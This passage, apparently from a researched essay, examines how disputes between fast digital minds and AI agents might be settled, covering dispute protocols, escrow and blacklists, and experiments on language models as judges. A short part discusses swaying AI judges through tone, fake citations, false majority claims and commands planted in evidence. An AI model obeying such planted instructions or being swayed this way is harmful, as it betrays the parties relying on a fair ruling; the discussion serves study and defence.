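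The arbitrators' pay may be another weakness. They receive 2% of the deal's value, so three humans sharing the fee on a $2,000 deal would each get about $13 for a case they had to decide within a day. Forfeited filing fees could add to this, but experienced arbitrators would probably want much more.

### Proof of the steps and proof of the result

Stone's main contribution is to distinguish between an agent's actions and their result, which software can easily confuse. An agent's activity log can prove that it took certain steps in a certain order, but not that those steps gave the owner what the contract promised. In the hotel case, a perfect log proves that the agent searched, chose a room, paid and received a confirmation, but the room was in the wrong city.

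The protocol sorts disputes into two groups. A program decides those that depend only on the records: whether somebody altered the log, whether the agent exceeded its spending limit, or whether its authority had expired. Arbitrators decide those that depend on meaning, such as whether the work was good enough, whether the instructions were clear, or whether the result suits the owner's purpose. The software also has to check that each complaint is in the right group, because a party might present a weak complaint about quality as a fault in the log.

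The refereed computations discussed earlier have the same boundary, since they work only where an agreed rule determines every step.

The parties can move some disputes across the boundary by writing tests into the contract. For the hotel, a test could require the address to contain "OR". For the designer, it could use the agreed set of ledgers suggested earlier. Under Stone's draft, passing every test settles the dispute automatically. But the draft also allows a complaint that work is unfit for its purpose even though it meets its formal terms, and it doesn't make clear which rule prevails. This conflict would come up often. A designer who knew the test ledgers could write a program that recognised them and printed the right answers. The program would pass every test but be useless for anything else.

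Stone warns against promising that software will resolve more than 90% of disputes, because that depends on how many owners write good tests. Two of the nine agents on the panel that helped develop the protocol dissented on this point. One estimated a 35–45% chance that a typical contract would contain adequate tests, and the other estimated 25%. Neither estimate is based on data. Stone also states that about 40% of Kleros cases depend on unclear terms, but cites only Kleros's home page.

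The hotel ruling shows how hard the second kind of dispute is. The hotel supplied the room that the agent booked. The buyer gave a vague instruction and the buyer's agent misread it, yet the hotel's side loses 70% of the price. A human arbitrator might well have made the buyer pay in full, on the ordinary principle that a business is responsible for what its agent does. Stone wants later arbitrators to follow this ruling in similar cases or explain why they don't, so a doubtful decision could affect many later ones.

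A ruling never erases the log. The arbitrators sign a separate record that points to the log and takes priority over it, and anyone can later check both. On appeal, a reviewer can therefore see what information the first panel had. Stone also recommends choosing arbitrators from different model providers and watching for pairs that agree too often, which is a sensible precaution against correlated errors. In the first version, though, one company, SwarmSync, chooses every arbitrator on the list.

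Nobody has yet shown that the system works on real disputes. Before general release, Stone requires a 90-day trial in which the software would process cases without deciding them. The trial must show, among other things, whether owners write usable tests, whether at least 60% of disputes resolve automatically, and whether arbitrators meet their deadlines.

### The earlier draft

*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), an older design, focuses on how the parties and the dispute service communicate. The claimant's agent files a complaint, the service notifies the other agent, and both submit evidence. A panel of AI systems, humans or a mix of the two then issues an award, as a data file that software can act on and a PDF for people to read. The service also links its records by fingerprint, as Stone's protocol does.

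Kotecha leaves most of the hard choices to the parties. They can pick arbitration, mediation or an expert who applies an agreed formula, and they set the deadlines in their own rules. In the sample claim, the claimant wants $5,000 because the response time exceeded a limit of 200 milliseconds. An expert could settle that very quickly from server logs. But the sample award gives the loser 30 days to pay, which a kilo-em would experience as 82 years. Stone's draft avoids that delay by keeping the money in escrow from the start.

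The two drafts also differ on who may begin a case. Kotecha has agents file disputes themselves, which saves the days that Stone allows for an owner to notice a problem. But a faulty agent could then file a baseless claim against someone before its owner noticed.

Kotecha names Consulate, the company behind the draft, as the protocol's first production deployment, but doesn't report any results or how many cases it has handled. The draft includes a made-up record for an AI arbitrator, with 15,420 completed cases and a response time under five minutes, to show how a directory might look.

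Both protocols are individual drafts, not adopted standards. They were submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards and lets people post such drafts without its endorsement. The IETF's page for Stone's draft shows that it has not entered any of the streams that lead to publication. Kotecha's draft was due to expire in April 2026.

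### A human panel for machine disputes

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes a much larger system in which separate institutions make the rules for agents, carry out their work and judge the results. A "Judicial DAO" does the judging. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose rules run partly as programs on a blockchain.

Ruan illustrates the system with an invented case. An AI agent checking payments for a financial firm blocks €340,000 meant for a Brazilian commodity trader because it has found a damaging news report from 2023. The trader's lawyers object that the problem has since been resolved. Three people get 72 hours to decide. They read the agent's recorded reasoning and find that the agent correctly applied a rule to escalate any bad press from the previous 36 months. They conclude that the rule is too strict, unanimously approve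 the payment and recommend an exception for resolved problems.

The panel catches a fault that no check of the log could, because the agent had followed its instructions exactly and the instructions were wrong. The slow part is the human judgment about whether a rule makes sense, which takes the panel three days, or about eight subjective years at *k* = 1,000. The firm then spends another 48 hours reviewing the new exception. Elsewhere in the same scenario, software notices within 11 seconds that a corrupted data feed is misleading an agent, freezes only that agent and has it working again in about six minutes. A kilo-em would experience those times as about three hours and four days.

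One of the three panel members works for the firm that blocked the payment, and a real claimant would have good reason to object to this. That member votes against the firm's original decision, but the panel is invented, so the vote is little evidence that a real employee would be impartial.

*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling payments between agents, gives humans less power. Several automated verifiers vote on whether an agent did what it promised. If they can't reach the required confidence, a human joins them as one more voter who can't overrule the rest. If the doubt remains, the case closes as "unverifiable" and nobody wins. Ordinary courts avoid that outcome by deciding in advance which side has to prove its claim, so a judge who is still unsure at the end can rule against that side.

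### Enforcement without a state

An award from any of these services is worth little if the loser can ignore it, and a human court would take far too long to make a kilo-em pay. The designers therefore rely on arrangements that need no police or bailiffs. The Legal Context Protocol's draft suggests escrow for deals valuable enough to justify tying up money. For large numbers of tiny deals, where a dispute would cost more than the purchase, it instead suggests that a trusted program check, before or around the time of payment, whether the seller delivered what it promised. Traders who deal with each other regularly can rely on reputation and refuse to do business with anyone on a shared blacklist.

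A bond works like escrow but covers the trader's conduct in general. Each agent in Ruan's system deposits tokens that it forfeits if it breaks the rules. In the invented scenario, the agent misled by the corrupted feed keeps its 6,200-token deposit because the data supplier caused the error. Someone has to decide who was at fault before taking a bond, so bonds make rulings easier to enforce but don't replace them.

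Exclusion deters cheating when

profit lost while excluded > gain from cheating × chance of not getting away with it⁻¹.

Exclusion deters cheating only if the lost profit, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the gain. Suppose a seller makes $1 of profit per subjective hour, could keep a $1,000 payment without delivering, and is certain to get caught. To deter the seller, exclusion has to last more than 1,000 subjective hours, which is about six weeks of clock time for a human and one hour for a kilo-em. Fast traders could therefore punish a cheat severely before a human court had started on the case.

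Shared blacklists could ruin an honest trader as quickly as a dishonest one. A kilo-em that earns barely enough to pay for its hardware might have to stop running if a false accusation left it without customers for six subjective weeks. A fair system would need to hear the accused before excluding it, or at least let it keep trading through escrow while the case was open.

Blacklists also fail if a cheat can return under a new name. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* therefore begins with the questions of who is ultimately behind an agent's action and on whose behalf they are acting. Today's agents have a person or company behind them, and a blacklist can name that owner. An independent digital mind might have no owner and could make a new copy of itself with no history. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share responsibilities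 and a reputation, in which case one copy's fraud would count against the others.

Even that may not deter a group whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for a common goal. Punishing one of them achieves little, so Bostrom and Shulman think sanctions might have to target the group's goals or whoever created its members. This would be harsh on members that took no part in the wrongdoing.

### Treaty bots

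Bostrom and Shulman also describe a more ambitious enforcer, the "treaty bot", an AI system built to carry out an agreement and committed to doing so. Many uses would need a system at least as capable as a human, such as those where the bot must interpret the agreement as well as execute it. The parties could then make deals that depend too much on judgment for an ordinary legal contract.

The designer and the client, for example, could give the fee to a treaty bot with instructions to pay for "reasonable support" of the client's files. The bot would examine the program, decide how much of the fee the designer had earned and pay it out. If it ran at their speed, neither would have to wait for a judge or a bank. But because the bot would be both arbitrator and escrow holder, a wrong decision would immediately lead to a wrong payment, unless the agreement provided for a second, different bot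 to review the decision.

Both parties would have to trust the bot, which raises the problem of hidden flaws discussed earlier. Bostrom and Shulman note that an organisation could more easily trust an enforcement bot for internal use, since it may trust everyone who built the bot. A clan of copies might therefore have reliable enforcement among its members long before it had any with outsiders. Treaty bots also wouldn't necessarily help two sides who can't agree on terms.

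The same technology could make agreements last too long. Exact copies of a committed mind could indefinitely protect a minority's rights or enforce a tyrant's orders. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early. At *k* = 1,000, even a ten-year agreement would bind its parties for 10,000 subjective years, so kilo-ems would want a way to amend it without the bot's consent.

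## Experiments on how well machines judge

AI arbitrators and treaty bots would be useful only if software can judge well, which is hard to measure when nobody agrees on the right answers. In one Indian dispute, a truck's insurance policy began on 19 December 2002. The owner said the truck was stolen on 23 December, but the insurer said it was stolen on 18 December, before the policy began. A district commission told the owner to go to a civil court. A state commission then ordered the insurer to pay, and a national commission upheld that order. In *DRAssist*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) tested language models as assistants in disputes like this and compared their answers with the final outcome, so a model that favoured the insurer here would count as wrong. If the owner had given up after the first decision, the case would have had no clear winner to compare the models' answers with.

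Researchers have used four main measures, and a judge can do well on any of them and still judge badly.

| Measure | How to test it | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human judges | Compare the model's decisions with theirs | The humans were wrong |
| Consistency | Give the model the same file many times | It makes the same mistake every time |
| Fidelity to the law | Change the legal rule and see whether the decision changes with it | The law is unclear, or applying it is unjust |
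| Resistance to irrelevant facts | Change a fact that should not matter | The model ignores relevant facts too |

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that three models and 123 retired judges gave in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. Because there was no correct sentence to compare against, the study measured accuracy against the judges' average. If judges as a group are too lenient, a model with better judgment would be scored as less accurate.

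### A war-crimes appeal in four versions

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by changing one detail of a case at a time. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, reused a case that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. In the case, a military commander from the former Yugoslavia was appealing a conviction for helping others commit war crimes. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had directed his help specifically towards the crimes.

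Half the files contained an earlier ruling that no such proof was necessary, which supported the conviction, and the other half contained a ruling that it was, which supported reversal. The files also described the defendant either as a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation after the war or as an unrepentant one who mocked the court. Whether he was remorseful had no obvious bearing on the legal question. Posner and Saran gave each of the four versions to OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times.

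The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The percentages follow from the differences and regression results in the paper.

| | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent supports reversal | Remorseful defendant | Unrepentant defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |

The precedent changed how often GPT-4o upheld convictions by 22 percentage points and how often the students did by 32, both in the direction the law supports. Sympathy for the defendant made no significant difference to either. The judges were 37 points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant man, though none of them mentioned sympathy in their reasons. They also upheld convictions more often when the precedent favored overturning them, but with only 31 judges, that difference could easily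 be due to chance.

Legal scholars call a judge who sticks to the legal materials a formalist. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to morality, policy and the people in front of them, and many realists think they should. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was a competent formalist. They also argue that it probably judged worse than the professional judges, because it decided like the students, and few people would say that students judge better than experienced judges.

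That argument assumes the professionals decided well in this experiment. They had one hour for a file in which the trial judgment alone averaged 164,000 words, and three of the 31 gave reasons that contradicted their own verdicts. GPT-4o was also limited, because it couldn't take in the whole file at once and worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it to consider sympathy, it mentioned the defendant's remorse but dismissed it. When they told it to reason as a legal realist, it gave policy arguments for the same result. Sympathy made a difference only when they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge. In that role, it agreed more often with the conviction of the remorseful man. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards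 the human judges, although the effect went in the opposite direction.

Posner and Saran first posted these results in January 2025, and GPT-4o has long been out of date. The published paper adds fourteen runs of the experiment with other models or settings, and in twelve of them the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Some of the newer models could read the full file, and sympathy did affect the decisions of a few of those, though not all in the same direction.

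### A car accident and a damages cap

A second paper by Posner and Saran, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), reports a clearer result from an ordinary lawsuit. It uses a case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A driver badly injures his passenger, causing $750,000 in pain and suffering and similar losses. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

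A Wyoming court follows a firm rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied which state the accident happened in and which party seemed more sympathetic, making eight versions. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times.

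GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each chose the intended law in all 200 runs, while the human judges did so 52% of the time. Older or smaller models ranged from 92% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 50% (GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout). Neither the judges nor any of the models favoured the more sympathetic party, so the judges' response to remorse in the war-crimes case may not be typical of how they decide.

Many of the judges seem to have avoided the cap. By the experimenters' reading of the law, the cap applied in 46% of the judges' cases, but the judges applied it in only 31%. Posner and Saran doubt that every departure was an error, because South Dakota's test lists several considerations and arguably lets a judge choose the law of the place of the accident. On average across the four versions under each state's law, the judges followed Wyoming's firm rule about 77% of the time and the intended reading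 of South Dakota's test about 45%. GPT-5's lead was therefore about 23 points where the law was clear, rather than 48. These figures are rough, because on average fewer than eight judges saw each version.

A realist could defend even some of the departures from the firm rule. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional. A court staffed entirely by judges like GPT-5 would have applied the cap until then. According to UChicago Law's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner has said in a lecture that language models are unlikely to replace human judges soon. *Judge AI*, however, describes a scenario in which AI decides low-stakes disputes that depend on the mechanical application of rules, and human judges review its decisions.

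In both experiments, the file contained the law the model needed. Models do much worse when they have to remember it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 1,042 questions without internet access. The best model got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were the right ones, and some did not exist. A court for kilo-ems would apply laws and customs newer than its judges' training, so it would have to put them in the file.

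### The same file twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave three models summaries of 500 American appeals on which the judges had split, and asked each model to name the winner of each case twenty times. Even with the models' randomness set to zero, Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43%, and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only different weight given to the arguments.

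Those models date from 2024, and experienced judges disagreed on the cases they were given. Newer models repeat their verdicts more reliably, at least on other tasks. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) asked models twice which of two answers to a question was better. On everyday questions, five language models from 2026 repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts.

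Even a little instability is dangerous if parties can refile. Suppose a model favours the designer with the unpaid bill in 30% of runs. If the designer could file five times and keep the best result, they would win 83% of the time. The court can prevent this by running the model many times itself, taking the majority answer and publishing the split. The loser could also see from a 16–4 split that the case was close, which would help them decide whether to appeal.

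Running a model repeatedly doesn't correct an error it makes every time. In the accident case, GPT-4.1 followed South Dakota's test in every run but gave the same wrong answer in every run under Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always chose the state where the parties lived. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) similarly distinguishes two problems with asking models about the ordinary meaning of words. Models give inconsistent answers, and even a consistent answer may not reflect what people understand the words to mean. Both problems would arise if a model had to decide what the designer and client meant by "reasonable support".

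### Language models on Polymarket disputes

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested models on real disputes with money at stake. They searched the records of about 140,000 Polymarket events and found 558 with disputed outcomes, 259 of which had reached a final result. They told five models to search the web for information available before UMA's decision, apply the market's rules and name the outcome. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

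| Model | Agreed with the final result | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Three features of the design could make these scores look better than they should. First, the models had instructions not to use later information, but a web search could still have turned up an article that revealed the result. Second, a market goes to a vote of UMA's token holders only after two disputes. The sample includes markets with a single dispute, so some of them probably never went to a vote and may have been easy. Third, Wen and colleagues compare the models with chance, but not with a program that always answers "No". If most of the markets ended in "No", such a program would have scored well.

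Agreement with UMA is also weak evidence that an answer is correct, because UMA's voting power is concentrated and some voters bet on the outcomes. A model that correctly answered that Ukraine had not agreed to the minerals deal would have been marked wrong in a test like this one, because Polymarket settled that market the other way. DeepSeek disagreed with the final result in 27 of the 259 markets, and the study counts all 27 against the model. To find out which side was right, independent reviewers would have to examine those markets without knowing which answer came from the model.

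The models predicted disputes poorly. Wen and colleagues gave four of them the rules of 549 markets that users had disputed and 549 that they had not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, sorting 57% correctly, where chance would give 50%. GPT-4o got only 40%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from messy events and conflicting reports, not from badly written rules. But bad wording may matter in ways the models couldn't recognise. Either way, two kilo-ems could not rely on models like these to predict which of their contracts will end in court.

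### What can sway a machine judge

A litigant will look for anything that sways the judge, relevant or not. Lukassen and colleagues tested several such influences by altering pairs of answers and counting how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the question with the answers unaltered. They tested language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no explanation.

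Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37 of every 100 verdicts for one language model from 2024 and 21 for another, but at most 6 for any of the five from 2026. The typed models were still sensitive to the order, and the worst changed 24. Some language models also still have the problem. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that when four models had to choose between two summaries of a text, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of their choices. A simple defence is to ask in both orders and average the results. Lukassen and colleagues found that this removes the bias, doubles the cost and has little effect on accuracy.

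Tone is harder to deal with. Rewriting the better of two answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful cut a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which would justify part of the fall. Tone biased the 2026 language models too. A court could adapt eBay's practice of having software write the buyer's first message. A program would turn both sides' statements into plain prose before the judge saw them, and the parties would check that it had left nothing out.

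An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, preferred longer answers, but all five of the 2026 language models were biased against a good answer padded with text that added nothing. Adding an invented citation to the better answer also cut the typical typed model's accuracy from 66% to 41%. Marking down an answer for a fake citation could be sensible, but a court would need to know whether real citations have the same effect.

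None of these tests planted a command in the evidence, such as an instruction to disregard the other side's documents. The closest test added a sentence claiming that most people preferred the worse answer. This claim biased five of the eight typed models and none of the 2026 language models. How developers adapt a model can matter more than which model they start with. The claim changed 6% of verdicts for the language model Qwen3.8-27B, but 26% and 27% for two typed models built from it. Resistance to a false claim about majority opinion doesn't prove resistance to a hidden command, so a court would still need protections like Shenzhen's, which keep raw case documents away from the AI agent.

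Skilled argument is a legitimate way to influence a judge, but only up to a point. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had four models write arguments for both sides of fifteen split appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Twenty judges, which were different models or the same models with different settings, then decided between randomly drawn arguments. Each advocate argued for either side equally often, so a judge who looked only at the merits would let each of them win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from that:

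persuadability = |wins for advocate A − wins for advocate B| / (2 × number of trials).

If A wins 75 of 100 trials and B wins 25, the result is 0.25. On average, the better advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63% to more than 90% of the time. Giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case barely changed these results. If the better advocates had been winning because they thought of better points, the summary should have helped the others catch up, so presentation probably mattered a lot.

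A judge that ignored the arguments and tossed a coin would score zero, so a low score isn't necessarily good. But a high score is worrying for digital parties, since the richer side could hire the better advocate model. The court could provide both sides with the same model.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kohli, a researcher at Apple, measured how much a panel gains from extra models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 short language problems, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. If *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), then

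effective number of independent judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

On the main set of problems, *r* was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 problems, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time, far less often than nine independent judges who agreed would have been.

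The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of problems, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. People also share errors, but to a lesser degree, and by the same measure Kohli's human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

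Other studies have also found that models make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models forecasting 568 events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, those three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. A court that picked the most accurate models for its panel would therefore tend to pick ones that make similar errors.

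These figures don't come from legal disputes, but the split appeals offer a hint that different models may lean the same way in legal cases. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 each agreed with the real court a little over half the time, so with nothing else in common they would have agreed with each other in about half the cases. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that they agreed in 79%. However, the two models tended to be unstable on different questions. A second model might therefore catch the first one's random errors while sharing most of its leanings. The summaries may also have favoured one side in some cases, which could have pushed both models towards the same answer.

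For an appeal, what matters is how often the reviewer repeats the first judge's mistake. If both judges have the same error rate *e*,

chance of repeating an error = *e* + *r* × (1 − *e*).

In the earlier example, the first judge got 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the losers appealed 80 of those errors. An independent reviewer that missed 10% of the errors it saw left about 30 wrong decisions, and a near copy left about 70. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, a reviewer would repeat 45% of the errors it saw, or 36 of the 80. Together with the 20 errors that nobody appealed and about two sound decisions that the reviewer reversed, that would leave about 58 wrong decisions. So a model from another company might be only a modest improvement on a copy.

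The court could do better by measuring the correlation between the particular models it uses. Correlations between Kohli's pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The least similar pair would repeat about a quarter of each other's errors, and the most similar pair nearly two thirds. But the court would need cases with known answers to measure the correlation, and a low correlation in contract disputes might not hold in fraud cases.

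Manipulation may be an even harder problem for appeals. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed models and the 2026 language models changed their verdicts on almost exactly the same prompts (correlation 0.95). A party whose emotional statement misled the first judge could probably mislead the second by resubmitting it. This is a good reason for the reviewer to work from a neutral rewrite of the file or to question the parties again.

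### Seconds, cents and untested disputes

Lukassen and colleagues also recorded how long each verdict took and what it cost.

| Judge | Time per verdict | Felt at *k* = 1,000 | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five language models from 2026 | 2.8–5.8 seconds | 46–97 minutes | $0.31–7.28 |
| Eight typed decision models | 0.25–2.9 seconds | 4–48 minutes | $0.02–0.20 |

The human judges in the accident case had 50 minutes, which a kilo-em would experience as five weeks. A language model spends most of its time writing its explanation, and a court that has to give reasons can't save that time by using typed models. But the court can afford to run a model many times. Ten runs of the most expensive model would cost about seven cents and, if done in parallel, would take no longer than one.

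These verdicts were on pairs of short answers. A real case file takes longer and costs more to read. The war-crimes file was about 200,000 words long, and Posner and Saran left out some models to stay within their budget.

The legal experiments also cover a narrow range of disputes. In the war-crimes and accident cases, the facts were already established, and the judge had to choose between two outcomes on a question of law. The split appeals came as summaries of a few paragraphs. The Polymarket disputes were about public facts that a model could look up. None of the models had to decide which of two witnesses was lying, notice that a party had withheld a document, or put a figure on a partial loss.

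The designer's case could require all three. The client might say that the designer promised on an unrecorded call to support the odd ledgers, and the designer might deny it. If the program works on four fifths of the ledgers, the fair payment could be four fifths of the fee, or much less if the client most needs the remaining ledgers. GPT-5's perfect score on the accident case is weak evidence of how well it would settle this dispute.

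## What fair procedure requires and whether people accept machine judges

A judge could decide every case correctly and still treat the parties unfairly, for example by ruling for the designer before the client had heard about the claim. Accuracy tests would not detect this. Courts have worked out what a fair procedure requires, and psychologists have studied how much it matters to the parties.

### The elements of a fair hearing

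The US Constitution requires due process before the government takes away someone's property, which can include a welfare payment. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court listed what people must get before a state can stop their welfare:

1. timely notice, with reasons
2. a chance to present arguments and evidence in person and to confront hostile witnesses
3. a lawyer, if they hire one
4. an impartial decision-maker
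5. a decision that rests only on the law and the evidence from the hearing
6. a statement of the reasons and of the evidence behind them.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court decided that not everyone is entitled to the whole list. A state agency had concluded from medical reports that a disabled worker named Eldridge had recovered. It wrote to him with its reasons and invited more evidence. He disputed the finding by letter, lost his benefits and sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first. The Court ruled against him after weighing three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of error together with the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

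Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so losing them for a while would usually do less harm than losing welfare. Specialists' reports mattered more than whether a witness seemed truthful, so a hearing before payments stopped would prevent few errors, and holding one for everybody who asked would be expensive. Eldridge could still have a hearing afterward, and would get the missed payments if he won.

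The Supreme Court also considered how long a wrongful deprivation might last. People in Eldridge's position waited over a year after losing their payments for a decision following a hearing, which a kilo-em would experience as more than a thousand years. A kilo-em that earns barely enough to pay for its hardware is also closer to the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*, who could lose the means to live while they waited.

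The Court gave no formula, but in a dispute about money, an extra step is worthwhile under this test if

interest at stake × fall in the chance of error > cost of the step.

Suppose an eight-hour hearing would cut the chance of a wrong decision about a $1,000 fee from 10% to 7%, which makes the hearing worth $30. As before, let each subjective hour of delay cost the parties one cent. If the judge and two advocates run at *k* = 1,000 and each costs ten cents per subjective hour, the hearing costs about $2.50, including delay, so the parties should have it. A human judge would take eight clock hours, and the delay alone would cost $80, which is more than the hearing is worth.

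Under this version of the test, a hearing is valuable only for the errors it prevents. But the designer might also want to tell its side to somebody who has to listen, even if that would not change the result.

### Whether a machine can be a tribunal

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time, before an "independent and impartial" tribunal established by law. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls heads civil justice in England and Wales, doubts that a machine can be such a tribunal. In a speech at Durham University, Vos (2025) argued that a machine can only imitate independence, because its programming and training dictate its answers. He conceded that upbringing and education shape human judges too. For him, the crucial difference is that machines have no emotions and can't show mercy. He called this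 his current view and said he could see both sides.

The argument from training proves too much, as Vos partly admits. The European Court of Human Rights usually assesses independence by asking who appoints the judges, how long they serve and what protects them from outside pressure. Similar questions apply to software. If a government could retrain a model after losing a case, the model would not be independent, however much it seemed to feel. It would have a better claim to independence if nobody could alter it without a published law.

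The argument from emotion does not apply to every digital judge. If an emulation works as Hanson describes, it would react to a remorseful defendant much as the original person would, and might be too sympathetic, like the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment. Vos's objection would still apply to an AI system with no feelings, though he also accepts that some people might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of decisions such as child custody.

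Vos has other reasons for caution. Many legal questions have more than one acceptable answer, and the law might stop developing if machines gave all the answers. Outsiders may be unable to check how a machine reached its decision. Above all, a court is the last resort. Someone who gets a wrong pension decision from a government computer can challenge it before a judge, but may have no way to challenge the judge's decision.

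Machine adjudication is easier to justify when the parties consent to it. In *AI in Arbitration*, Vos (2026) sees no great problem if two companies agree to let a machine settle their disputes, since they can already choose their arbitrator and the law that applies. Courts are different because they bind people who never agreed. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) argues that courts should not impose machine-made decisions without the parties' fully informed consent, and that abandoning human judges would in any case need legislation, which might keep a final appeal to a human.

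Many of the disputes in eBay's figures ended without any ruling, which weakens Vos's use of those figures as evidence that people already accept machine decisions.

A consent rule would also be hard to apply to kilo-ems, because agreeing to a machine judge is hardly a free choice when the alternative is a human court that takes eight subjective centuries. A human who faces a two-year wait for damages is under similar but milder pressure. Article 6 also guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time, which no human court could provide to a kilo-em. Present law does not give digital minds these rights, but a legislature that extended Article 6 to them would have to decide which part of it to relax.

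### European rules on machine decisions

Under the European Union's AI Act, software is high-risk if it helps judges research the facts and law or apply the law to a case. Vos points out that this definition mentions only assistance, but thinks it would be surprising if the definition excluded software that makes the decision itself. The Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while the systems are in use.

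That duty does not yet bind courts. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the EU approved changes to the Act in June 2026 that postponed the main deadline for such systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. The oversight duty stayed the same. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as a simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly provided more time.

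Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, including one for explicit consent. Britain kept a version of the rule after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosens it. Vos still counted Article 22 as a source of legal uncertainty in August 2026. Article 22 would protect a human client in a dispute with a kilo-em, but not the kilo-em, because the GDPR covers only natural persons.

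Both laws depend on how much the human does. Vos imagines a judge who receives 1,000 machine recommendations and, under pressure of time and money, approves them. In an eight-hour day, that judge would have about 29 seconds for each, which is too little time to read most contracts, let alone find a flaw in a machine's reasoning about one. The review would also be too slow for kilo-em parties, since those whose cases came last would wait eleven subjective months.

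A human could instead oversee a fast court by testing it before use, checking a sample of its decisions and switching it off if the sample looked bad. Whether this counts as effective oversight is a legal question, but it would probably catch more errors than a person hurriedly signing 1,000 decisions, and the parties would not have to wait for it.

### Experiments with robot judges

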